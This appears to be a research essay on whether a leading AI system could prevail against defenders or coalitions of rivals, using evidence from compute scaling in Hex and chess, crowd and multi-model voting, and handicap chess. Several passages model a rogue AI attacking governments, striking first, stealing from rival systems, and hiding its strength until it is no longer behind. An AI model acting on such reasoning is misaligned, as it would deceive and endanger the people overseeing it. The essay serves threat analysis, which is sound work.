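A government or company defending itself against a hostile AI system only needs the attack to fail, so a draw is as good as a win. If both sides also defended nearly perfectly and started on equal terms, the leader could be measurably more capable than its rivals and still rarely succeed in attacking them. Whether abilities outside games have ceilings of this kind is a separate question.

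How much draws protect the defenders depends on whether the attacker can try again. In Pohl's first balanced test, Stockfish won 6.4 percent of its games. An attacker with the same chance in each attempt, and nothing to lose by failing, would have a 48 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If a loss would end the attacker's campaign but it could try again after every draw, it would have about a 76 percent chance of succeeding before it lost, since Stockfish won 64 of the 84 decisive games in that test. Defenders who rely on draws therefore have to limit the number of attempts or penalize failed ones.

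The starting position matters at least as much, and few real conflicts start even. A rogue AI system with little money and few computers would be like a chess engine on the worse side of a lopsided opening. A lead like Stockfish's would sometimes save it from losing, but would almost never let it win. Its prospects would be much better if it struck first, or found a flaw in its rivals' defenses before they did, because it might then start near the border between a draw and a win. From that position it could beat slightly weaker rivals, even ones that could hold it to a draw almost indefinitely from an even start.

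## How much playing strength does extra computation buy?

A game-playing program can gain an advantage by using more compute, which is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running it. Compute is easy to count, so an experimenter can give one program exactly twice as much as another and see how often it wins. The results show how large a lead in compute is needed to produce a large capability margin.

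### The Hex experiment

The cleanest measurement comes from Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board. The first to connect their two sides with an unbroken chain wins, and draws are impossible. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used AlphaZero, an algorithm that DeepMind developed for chess, shogi and Go, to train about 200 neural networks to play Hex. An AlphaZero program starts by playing at random and improves by playing against itself. It searches possible continuations for better moves than the network would pick alone, then trains the network to pick those moves.

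Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and networks ranging from a single artificial neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 copies of the networks at intervals during training and had every copy play 1,024 games against every other copy for the same board, about 700 million games in total. The best copies also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards this small, so he could measure how far each rating was from perfect play.

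Jones took the best-rated network at each amount of training compute. On every board, the ratings stayed flat at first, then rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, and stopped rising at perfect play. There were no sudden jumps, and the results on small boards predicted those on larger ones. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

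In Jones's summary, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. His fitted slope implies slightly more, about 70 percent. When he rated every network only by its games against one top player, the slope was 600 points, which implies 74 percent.

### Why doubling might give two thirds

Jones credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with pointing out that a very simple model gives almost the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two times out of three.

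In general, a player with n draws beats a player with m draws with probability n / (n + m). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with compute as the strength, and it gives 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. The result holds however the random numbers are distributed, because only their order matters.

Jones suggested that a Hex player might have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that the player with the better strategy wins, though he allowed that this model's match with the results could be a coincidence. The model assumes extra compute only gives a player more tries. A player that learned from its earlier tries should do better than the model predicts, and one that kept trying similar things should do worse. If ten rivals could pool all their tries, they would equal a leader with ten times the compute of each, but separate players may not be able to combine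 their tries so fully.

Jacob Hilton later applied the model to AI systems doing tasks, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. He used data from METR, an organization that measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Here the AI system and the task both draw numbers, longer tasks draw more numbers, and the system succeeds if it draws the highest number. The idea is that a longer task probably contains a harder step, and that the hardest step decides the outcome. Under this model, a system that completes half of one-hour tasks should complete a third of two-hour tasks.

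The model also predicts how steeply success should fall as tasks get longer. With the predicted steepness set to 1, the measured steepness for 14 AI systems, from GPT-2 to o1, ranged from 0.71 to 1.13. Most were a little below 1, which Hilton says we'd expect if the task lengths were noisy estimates. The figure for human testers was 0.56, a much worse fit. Hilton also notes that AI systems sometimes fail on steps that are easier than the hardest one. Toby Ord replied that it would be more natural to require the system to pass every step in turn.

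### Other board games

Neumann and Gros ran a similar experiment with Connect Four and Pentago, two games about getting pieces in a row. They trained each kind of network six times from different random starts, and rated 1,326 Connect Four players and 714 Pentago players. Ratings again rose steadily with each multiplication of training compute until the players were perfect or close to it. But each tenfold increase added only about 220 points in both games, so a player with twice the compute would score about 59 percent against one with half as much.

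Neumann and Gros express these slopes as powers. Strength grew as compute to the power 0.55 in their games and roughly 1.3 in Hex. This power is the exponent m in Tullock's contest formula, with compute as the resource. Neumann and Gros don't know why the power is so much higher in Hex. The cause may be the game itself, or that Jones varied the number of layers in his networks while they kept theirs fixed.

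Playing strength also depends on how a developer spends the compute. Neumann and Gros found that the best network size grows with the compute available, and that DeepMind's AlphaZero networks for chess, shogi and Go were far smaller than the best size implied by this trend. If the trend holds for those games, networks up to a hundred times larger would have played better after the same training compute.

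Although a bigger network isn't always better, the gains from size are usually regular, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) examines why. In Connect Four and Pentago, a few positions come up constantly and most come up rarely. The tenth most common position appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. The networks evaluated the common positions most accurately, and larger networks were more accurate overall.

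In checkers and Oware (another name for awari), ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Pieces leave the board in both games, so many matches reach the same few endings, which become some of the most common positions. The largest Oware networks got better at these endings while losing what they had learned about openings, which matter far more. Networks trained with different settings got higher ratings, so the largest networks hadn't reached perfect play.

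### Training longer or thinking longer

A program can also use compute during the game, by searching more continuations before each move. On the 9×9 board, Jones found that a player with ten times the training compute could keep the same rating with about a fifteenth of the compute per move. A rival with a tenth of the leader's training compute could therefore catch up by using about fifteen times as much compute per move. Jones suggests the trade is so even because a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to prepare the network for all of them.

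Fogelson and colleagues note that in Jones's results, the gains from extra search eventually level off. The rival also has to repeat its extra search on every move, while the leader only had to train once. That might be manageable in a single decisive contest, but it would be a severe handicap in millions of small ones, or in any contest where speed matters.

### Chess engines with more processors and more time

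Stockfish's developers have measured how much extra search improves play over many thousands of games. A thread is one of several parts of a search that run at the same time on a computer's processors. In the table, "10 seconds" and "60 seconds" are the time each player had for the whole game, not counting a small amount added per move.

| Stronger side | Weaker side | Wins–draws–losses | Elo lead |
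|---|---|---|---|
| 8 threads, 10 seconds | 1 thread, 10 seconds | 1606–540–15 | 327 |
| 1 thread, 80 seconds | 8 threads, 10 seconds | 995–2104–348 | 66 |
| 8 threads, 60 seconds | 1 thread, 60 seconds | 476–521–3 | 179 |
| 1 thread, 480 seconds | 1 thread, 60 seconds | 561–434–5 | 218 |

Eight threads play much better than one, but not as well as one thread given eight times as long, because threads running at the same time duplicate some work and can't use each other's unfinished results to direct their search. The loss is fairly small. Adding the first two leads suggests that searching eight times as long gained about 393 points in ten-second games, and eight threads provided 83 percent of that. Later tests found that the loss shrinks as the search gets longer.

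The same eightfold increase in time added only 218 points in one-minute games. According to the forum thread *SMP SF Formula*, these longer games were played before Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020, so the figures are old. But the same pattern appears with other engines. In a 2013 test of Houdini 3, doubling the search from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move gained about 300 points, while doubling it from 2 million to 4 million gained about 80.

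In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, a post on the TalkChess forum, Kai offers a rule of thumb for Komodo 5, another engine of that period. Each doubling of thinking time gains 107 × t^(−0.2) Elo points, where t is the thinking time per move in seconds. That is 107 points at one second per move and about 40 at three minutes, the pace of a serious tournament. By this formula, each doubling gains 13 percent less than the one before, so even unlimited time would add only about 820 points to the one-second rating, though this extrapolates far beyond anything Kai could test.

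By March 2026, doubling a top engine's speed gained it almost nothing, compared with about 70 Elo points in the past, according to Blass in another TalkChess thread, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*. Blass thought the gain would be larger in a version of chess without draws.

Draws do explain much of the decline, because the side with less compute drew more often in the longer games. In the table, the eight-thread side won about 107 games for each loss in ten-second games, and about 159 in one-minute games. The losses are too few for an exact comparison, but the advantage of the side with more compute was not obviously smaller in the longer games.

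A newer comparison measured how much extra compute it takes to offset three years of better programming. The developers gave Stockfish 14, from 2021, more and more time against Stockfish 17, from 2024, until the two were about even. The older version needed about six times as long as the newer one in ten-second games and, by extrapolation, about sixteen times as long in one-minute games. When games started from uneven openings, each doubling of time gained the older version about 61 points in the short games and 39 in the long ones.

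Weaker programs have more room to improve. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an AlphaZero-style chess program whose score against a fixed opponent rose from 32 to 75 percent as its search grew from 200 to 1,600 steps per move. The fitted gain was about 81 points per doubling of search steps.

### AI agents on open-ended problems

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) extends these measurements beyond board games. It rates programs that learn single-player tasks, using simulated matches between them, and fits the same kind of straight line, in which each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of Elo points.

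In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) tested four AI agents built on language models, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, on fourteen open-ended problems, such as packing rectangles or speeding up calculations on graphics chips. Each agent could keep improving its solution until it had used 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that language models read and write. The researchers compared the best solutions reached at different token budgets and counted the better of each pair as the winner.

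They compared the agents with the random-number model. An agent that started from scratch each time and kept its best attempt would follow the model exactly, gaining 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Several of the real agents gained faster than this at first, presumably because they could build on their earlier work. But in the pooled results, all four had fallen below the 400-point rate by the largest budgets, so they would have gained more from starting over than from continuing.

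Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits early to one approach and becomes less able to abandon it as the session continues. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens among three separate sessions and keeping the best solution scored 264 points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones.

In contests lasting ten to fourteen days, by contrast, the strongest human programmers gained more from each doubling of their time than from the previous one. In one contest, the top ten people overtook the agents within days. Those agents used models from around mid-2026, and newer models may keep learning for longer. If they do, extra running compute could become worth much more than it is in chess.

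### What a rating gap costs in compute

The table converts these slopes into the compute a leader would need, relative to one rival, to have a given chance of winning a game without draws.

| Evidence | Elo points per doubling | Compute for a 76% chance | Compute for a 91% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, training | 150 | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| Random-number model | 120 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
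| AlphaZero-style chess, search | 81 | 5.5 times | 31 times |
| Connect Four and Pentago, training | 66 | 8 times | 66 times |
| Stockfish 14, one-minute games | 39 | 35 times | over 1,000 times |

The last row probably overstates the leader's advantage, since it assumes that later doublings of compute add as much strength as earlier ones. A 10 percent lead in compute helps very little at any of these rates. The leader would win about 53 percent of games at the Hex rate and 51 percent at the Connect Four rate.

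The compute a leader needs depends even more on what counts as victory than on the game. At the Hex rate, a leader needs only about 1.3 times a rival's compute to have a 90 percent chance of winning most of a hundred independent games. To have the same chance of beating ten such rivals in a row, it needs about 38 times a rival's compute at the Hex rate and nearly 4,000 times at the Connect Four rate.

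These exchange rates apply only between the two plateaus that Jones found. Extra compute doesn't help on the lower plateau or once play is perfect. The rates also apply only if both sides use equally good methods. If a leader ran Stockfish 17 and a rival ran Stockfish 14 on identical computers, the gap in playing strength could be as large as if the leader had many times the rival's compute. Comparing the compute of two AI developers could therefore miss most of the gap between their systems.

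Extra compute may also add far less strength outside games. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that a language model needs roughly 90 times as much training compute to halve its error rate on a given kind of task, if its methods stay the same. In the earlier example of a contest decided by rare mistakes, halving the error rate gave about a two-thirds chance of winning, which in Hex takes only twice the compute.

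## How much do weaker players gain by pooling their efforts?

Suppose that N equally able rivals form a coalition against one leader, and that their Bradley–Terry strengths simply add up. The leader then needs N times the strength of one rival for an even chance. On the Elo scale, that is a lead over each rival of

400 × log₁₀(N)

points. For a 90 percent chance, the leader needs nine times the coalition's strength, which adds another 382 points.

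| Rivals in the coalition | Lead for an even chance | Lead for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 502 |
| 10 | 400 | 782 |
| 100 | 800 | 1,182 |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,582 |

Adding members is an inefficient way for a coalition to offset a stronger player's lead. Doubling the coalition makes up only 120 points, and if the lead grows by another 400, the coalition has to grow tenfold to keep up.

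The leader needs almost the same margin to beat ten rivals acting together (782 points) as to beat ten rivals one after another without a defeat (790 points). The margins are close because, when the leader is far ahead, its chance of losing to ten pooled rivals and its chance of losing at least one of ten separate contests are both about ten times its chance of losing to a single rival. If one defeat would eliminate the leader, it gains little by facing its rivals one at a time, unless each victory makes it stronger.

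Adding the strengths of two systems rated 1,500 gives a combined rating of 1,620, and the pair's chance of beating a leader rated 2,600 is about 1 in 280. Adding the ratings themselves gives nonsense. The pair would count as one system rated 3,000 and would beat the leader ten times out of eleven. Raising every rating by 1,000 points changes no forecast between individuals, but the pair would then count as 5,000 against 3,600 and would almost never lose.

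### When strengths add in full

The rivals' strengths add in full in the random-number model from the previous section, because the side with the best idea wins and it makes no difference whether ten ideas come from one mind or ten. This requires that the rivals' ideas be independent and that the coalition recognize the best one and act on it.

Some problems have only right and wrong answers. If each rival has a chance p of finding a right one, at least one of N independent rivals finds it with probability

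1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p at 10 percent, ten rivals succeed 65 percent of the time and thirty succeed 96 percent of the time. This assumes every problem is equally hard for them. Suppose each rival has a 20 percent chance on half the problems and no chance on the other half. Each rival's average chance is still 10 percent, but ten rivals now solve only 45 percent of the problems, and no number of them can solve more than half. As in Grace's example of the mathematicians, a leader that can solve the other half has an advantage that adding more rivals can't offset.

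Finding one good idea is only one kind of group task. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) uses a classification from the psychologist Ivan Steiner, in which a group's result may be the sum of its members' efforts, or the best, the average or the worst of them, depending on the task.

When a conflict consists of many small contests, weaker players together achieve close to the sum of what each would achieve alone. Suppose AI systems try to steal money from each other, and their ratings set the odds of each attempt. A rival rated 400 points below the leader succeeds against it once in eleven attempts on average, so eleven such rivals, each trying once per round, average one success per round. They don't need to agree on a plan, because the money each one steals adds to the total.

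This picture rests on assumptions that favor the rivals. It treats their attempts as independent, but if they run similar software, one good defense may stop all eleven. It assumes that everyone notices a theft and can respond, so the leader can't prepare in secret and take everything at once. It also ignores what the systems cost to run. The leader's owner could spend what eleven rivals cost on more copies of the leader.

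When a coalition's success depends on the worst effort by any member, adding members makes it weaker. Suppose ten rivals share a secret, and each has a 95 percent chance of keeping the leader out of its computers. The secret is safe only if all ten succeed, which happens about 60 percent of the time.

### Voting and shared mistakes

A coalition that can't tell which idea is best may settle the matter by vote. The classic result about voting is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If voters choose independently between two options, and each is right with the same probability p above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The chance of a wrong majority among N voters is at most

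e^(−2N(p − ½)²)

and usually much smaller. Eleven voters who are each right 60 percent of the time produce a correct majority 75 percent of the time, and 101 voters do so 98 percent of the time. But if each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of 101 is right only 2 percent of the time. When there are many options, the right one doesn't need half the votes, only more than any other.

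Voting works badly when people find the same questions hard. Suppose each voter is right 80 percent of the time on six questions out of ten, and 30 percent of the time on the other four, for an average of 60 percent. A very large group gets nearly all of the first six right and nearly all of the other four wrong, so it gains nothing by voting and also scores 60 percent. A vote can also lose a good idea that only one member has had.

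Statisticians describe shared mistakes with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the members' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The formula that Parshakov applied to rounds of Counter-Strike works here too, so N members are worth N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent ones, and never more than 1/ρ. If we assume that a coalition's strength grows with this effective number of members, we can estimate the lead that gives the leader an even chance against it. The estimate is rough because the formula describes averages rather than the search for one best idea.

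| Correlation | Lead that offsets 10 rivals | Lead that offsets 100 rivals | Lead that offsets any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 800 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 288 | 385 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 104 | 119 | 120 |
| 0.8 | 34 | 38 | 39 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between rivals makes a hundred of them worth fewer than ten independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of them is worth less than two independent ones.

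### Champions against the World

In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player alive, played one game over the internet against the World, a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Kasparov had 12 hours for each move, and the World had 30 hours to analyze, discuss and vote on each of its own. Microsoft, which hosted the game, recruited four teenage experts to recommend moves, and team members argued about the moves on a bulletin board. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

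If the strengths of 50,000 players rated 1,500 simply added up, the team would have played at about 3,380, some 500 points above the highest rating any human has reached. The World played far better than its typical member, but far below that level.

The team's strength came largely from organization. Irina Krush, one of the four experts, collected suggestions and refutations from the bulletin board into a single growing analysis, and stronger players began sending her their ideas. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. In 1996, Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an internet crowd that voted without such help.

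The World lost because its voters passed over good moves that had already been proposed. After the 50th move, perfect play by both sides would have led to a draw. On the 54th, three of the four experts recommended moves that would have kept the draw, but the voters chose Krush's suggestion instead, which led to a forced loss.

*Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, by TarjeiJS for Chess.com, describes a similar game that Carlsen played in 2025. The back-row pieces started in random positions, so neither side could rely on known openings. More than 143,000 people signed up to play against Carlsen. Five coaches advised them, and they cast 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 per move. According to LatestLY, each side had 24 hours for a move, and Chess.com had predicted that Carlsen would win by a wide margin. The game ended in a draw after 32 moves.

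The crowd nearly lost the game on the fifth move, when 35 percent voted for a blunder that would have given away a piece. The move the World played got only 700 more votes. Later, the players became better organized. They looked for losing moves, warned each other about them, and agreed in advance on replies to Carlsen's likely moves. Carlsen thought the World had played soundly but not very adventurously. The draw is weak evidence that the crowd was as strong as Carlsen, because a weaker side can draw by playing cautiously.

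Other crowds did worse. Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* reports that Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, beat about 70,000 players in 2024, and that Carlsen beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014. The champions won four of these five games and drew the other. Five games are too few to give a crowd a rating, and the crowds differed in size and in their advisers. Some of the 1999 voters also used chess programs, and Kasparov sometimes consulted two other players.

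### Teams of game programs

Experiments with programs give more reliable results because programs can play thousands of games. In *Consultation Algorithm for Computer Shogi* (2011), Obata, Sugiyama and colleagues had three programs vote on every move in shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. The team played better than any of the three programs alone.

In *A System-Design Outline of the Distributed-Shogi-System Akara 2010*, Hoki, Yokoyama and colleagues used the same method with four programs and measured the gain. Each player, including the team, played 1,000 games against the program Gekisashi, with four seconds per move.

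| Player | Win rate against Gekisashi |
|---|---|
| Vote of all four programs | 73% |
| Bonanza | 62% |
| Gekisashi (by definition) | 50% |
| YSS | 37% |
| GPS Shogi | 36% |

If the four strengths had added fully, the team would have won 79 percent of its games. Voting put the team 88 Elo points above Bonanza, its best member, and full addition would have put it 146 points above. The team therefore got about 60 percent of that gain, even though two of its members were much weaker than Bonanza. In October 2010, a larger version of the system, Akara 2010, beat Ichiyo Shimizu, the first time a machine had defeated a professional shogi player in a public game.

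Hoki and colleagues also split one program's search among eight computers, and it had a win rate of at least 70 percent against the same program on a single computer. That is a gain of about 150 rating points or a little more, compared with 361 if the strengths of the eight computers had added in full. Stockfish gained far more from eight threads on one machine, where the parts of the search can exchange results quickly. Rival systems built by different developers may find it hard to share their work so closely.

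Programs gain most from voting when they have different weaknesses. Marcolino, Jiang and Tambe illustrate this in *Multi-agent Team Formation* with five players and four equally common kinds of position. Two players choose the right move in three of the four kinds, and the other three players do so in only two.

| Player | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | wrong | right | right |
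| B | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| C | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| D | right | right | wrong | right |
| E | wrong | wrong | right | right |

In every position, three of the five pick the best move, so a majority vote always selects it. A team of copies of A would pick the wrong move in a quarter of positions, however many copies it had.

Marcolino and colleagues proved that a mixed team can beat copies of the best player only if some member does better than that player in at least one kind of position. They also tested a mixed team of Go programs against Fuego, one of the strongest programs of the time. Voting raised the win rate by 17 percent, and the mixed team did 7 percent better than a team of Fuego copies. Settling tied votes in favor of a stronger member improved the team's results by another 12 percent.

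*Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win* (Jiang, Marcolino and colleagues, 2014) extended the theory with a model in which a team of copies keeps making mistakes however large it grows, whereas a sufficiently diverse team approaches perfect play. A coalition of a few AI systems with different training might therefore be stronger than thousands of copies of one system.

A coalition may also choose well between ideas that no member could judge perfectly. In an arrangement called 3-Hirn, two strong chess programs each proposed a move and a much weaker human player picked one. The trio played better than either program alone.

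### Teams of language models

Whether groups of weaker language models can match a stronger one depends mostly on how they choose between their answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 fairly small models in teams of up to thirty copies. Averaged over the models, a single copy solved 34 percent of a set of school math problems, and at least one of thirty copies solved 54 percent. But when the copies voted on an answer, going from two copies to thirty raised accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points on any of five sets of questions.

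This is because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. The average correlation was 0.78, and thirty copies were worth between 1.07 and 1.53 independent ones. By the rough conversion used above, a lead of 12 to 74 points could offset thirty such copies, compared with 591 points if their strengths added in full.

The researchers asked the models to answer before explaining, which probably understated the benefit of voting. Two models reasoned first despite this instruction, and they gained 3 and 7 points from voting.

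Letting the copies read each other's answers and try again helped much more. Accuracy on the math problems rose from 34 to 62 percent, but one partner helped as much as 29. To find out why, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gave some copies only their own earlier answers and others irrelevant text in place of their partners' answers. On math problems, these copies improved about as much as the ones that debated, so most of the gain came from a second look. Debate also made the answers more alike. On one set of hard multiple-choice questions, the answers from thirty debating copies were hardly more varied than those from a single copy.

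In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, thirty copies of the second-best model scored 83.0 percent even after three rounds, while one copy of the best model scored 84.7 percent. The best team of five different models scored 83.2 percent by vote on a held-out set of questions, below the 86.8 percent its strongest member scored alone, because the other four could outvote that member.

Rough numerical estimates were an exception. The averaged answers of five models from different developers were typically off by a factor of about 28, compared with 63 for the best single model. The models often erred in different directions, so averaging canceled out some of the error.

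More capable models have the same trouble. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) formed teams of four from models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The teams discussed each problem for four rounds and then voted. In some tests, the researchers told the team which member was best at the problem. The last column of the table shows the score a team would get if it always picked a correct answer when any member had one.

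| Test | Best single model | Team | Team told who is best | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

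Each test had only 100 problems, so differences of a point or two mean little. But the teams never beat their best member unless they were told whom to trust, and then they usually did. On Humanity's Last Exam, the four models together could answer far more questions than any one of them, but the team didn't use most of that knowledge.

Transcripts from separate exercises, such as ranking survival equipment after a crash on the moon, show how this happens. The models tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, even when they knew who the expert was. Teams of eight did worse relative to their expert than teams of two. The same habit protected teams from sabotage, since a member instructed to ruin the result did little harm. This would help a coalition if the leader had corrupted one of its members.

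### Dividing up the work

Coalitions can also split a large task into parts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams that had the same total compute. In financial analysis, where several agents can look into different questions at once, using a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 35 to 63 percent. In planning how to craft objects in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, a single agent succeeded 57 percent of the time, while the various kinds of team succeeded only 17 to 35 percent of the time. The teams invented unnecessary subtasks and used up their compute on messages. In general, teams did worse than a single agent once that agent could do more than about 45 percent of the tasks.

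This comparison is less favorable to teams than the one a leader's rivals would face, because Kim and colleagues divided a fixed amount of compute among the team, while each new member of a real coalition would bring its own.

Extra members can't speed up steps that have to happen in order, however. If a share s of the work is of this kind, N workers finish at most

N / [1 + (N − 1)s]

times as fast as one. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It is the same formula as the one for correlated voters, with the share of sequential work in place of the correlation. Ten workers finish a job that is one tenth sequential at most 5.3 times as fast, and no number of workers can finish it more than ten times as fast. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports tests with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Teams generally gained more speed on highly parallel tasks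 than on sequential ones, as the law predicts, though the results varied between models.

Coordination itself uses resources. In experiments on building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose as more joined.

Some defensive work would be easy to divide. A thousand AI systems could each check a different part of a large program for security flaws, and anyone could test the flaws they found. Responding to an attack in progress is harder to divide, because each decision depends on what the attacker has just done. So a coalition might be much stronger than the leader while preparing its defenses, but not much stronger than its own best member once the attack begins.

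## When does a weaker player beat a much stronger one?

Besides pooling, weaker players can make up for a gap in skill by starting with an advantage, or by finding a flaw in the stronger player's game and repeatedly exploiting it. In chess, a strong player may give a weaker opponent "odds" by removing one or more of their own pieces before the game, and in Go the weaker side may put extra stones on the board. Weaker players have used both methods to win games they had almost no chance of winning based on the players' ratings.

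### An amateur with an extra queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal measured how large a head start an ordinary player needs against a much stronger one. titotal, whose rating was an estimated 1,100, played Stockfish 14, estimated at 3,549. Without a head start, titotal would have about one chance in 1.3 million, according to the Elo formula.

| Pieces missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
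|---|---|
| Knight | Lost every game |
| Rook | Won about 2% |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
| Queen | Won 9 of 10 |

titotal's method was to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, a full set of chess pieces is worth 39 points, and a set without its queen is worth 30, so titotal began with 30 percent more material. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, the count would be 27 to 18, a 50 percent advantage, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces left to set traps with.

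The rook helped much less than its nominal value suggests. It is worth five points, against six for two bishops, but it starts shut in a corner and usually does little until late in the game. By then, Stockfish had won back most of the lead. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives estimates consistent with this: if a particular pawn counts as 1, a missing rook is a disadvantage of about 4, a missing bishop 3.5 and a missing queen 8. So resources only help if their owner can use them in time. A government's money and factories might help as little as that rook did if they took months to turn into defenses.

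titotal was answering Robert Miles, who had compared humanity's chances against a superintelligent AI to an amateur's against a grandmaster, a player with the highest title in chess. An amateur with an extra queen can beat even Stockfish, titotal replied, so people might defeat a far more intelligent system if they caught it early, while it still relied on them for electricity and computers. A less intelligent AI system that cooperated with people might defeat it too. The weak point is the word "early", since a capable system has good reason to hide until it is no longer so far behind. titotal also accepts that secrets, betrayal and new technology, none of which exist in chess, would favor the more intelligent side.

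### An engine that expects mistakes

Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent for this test because it picks the move that works best against perfect replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, so it gives little preference to moves that set traps. A good human player in the same position would keep the pieces on the board, complicate the game and wait for a blunder.

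The developers of Leela, Stockfish's old rival, have built versions that play more like this. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they trained a network on games in which Leela played without a knight against an engine that imitates strong humans. The new version then played without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match, with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds a move. It won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. The best earlier result by an engine under these conditions was 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses.

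A change to the search also helped. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) had Leela play without its queen against a fixed opponent and recorded how often it won.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, more compute eventually made Leela worse. A deeper search finds the replies that refute each trap, so Leela stops setting traps, even though this opponent would have fallen into many of them. Joshi's search examines the opponent's replies only briefly and then freezes its forecast of how likely each one is. The forecast still includes plausible mistakes, while Leela keeps searching its own moves in depth. This change gained Leela about 150 Elo points against humans online.

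These versions have since beaten some of the best players in the world. The table combines results from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), Leela Chess Zero's report on the Jerusalem event, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Each player has about three minutes for the game in blitz and about 90 minutes in classical chess.

| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Leela's score |
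|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, blitz | 14 out of 16 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, blitz | 9.5 out of 14 |
| Rook | Players in the world's top 50, blitz | 44.5 out of 59 |
| Rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2,166, classical | 22 out of 31 |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, blitz | 14 out of 34 |

In the March 2026 challenge, Leela gave up its queen for the opponent's knight, and only Xiong, who has a blitz rating above 2,700, came out ahead. In more than 400 games against titled players at the slower of the two speeds, Leela performed like a grandmaster rated about 2,600.

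A player with an extra queen can still lose to a much stronger one. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, a thread on the TalkChess forum, reports that the grandmaster Nikita Petrov, playing with an extra queen, won 21 games against LeelaqueenOdds, drew 15 and lost 79. In a post that Father quotes in the same thread, a player rated 1,400 reports losing every game with an extra queen, the first move and 15 minutes on the clock. That player was probably at least as good as titotal, who won nine out of ten games from a similar position against Stockfish. So that experiment greatly understated how well a stronger player can do from a losing position if it has learned what mistakes its opponents make.

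Humans do much better against Leela when they have more time. Playing a rook down, Leela had a performance rating of about 2,900 in blitz but only 2,320 in classical games. Winning was still hard. Every player who beat Leela in Jerusalem scored at least 97 percent on a computer's measure of accuracy, and some players lost with scores above 90 percent. Avoiding defeat was easier, because Leela often allows a draw by repetition when it is still far behind. The humans drew or won 13 of the 31 games, which would be a decent record for defenders who only needed to stop an attack.

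### What a head start is worth

The same handicap offsets a much larger rating gap between strong players than between weak ones. titotal quotes estimates of the rating gap that an extra knight offsets, made by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the Leela odds project.

| Rating of the player with the extra knight | Lead it offsets |
|---|---|
| About 2,400 | 1,000 |
| 1,800 | 600 |
| 1,400 | 400 |
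| 1,100 | 300 |
| 900 | 200 |
| Average eight-year-old | 50 |

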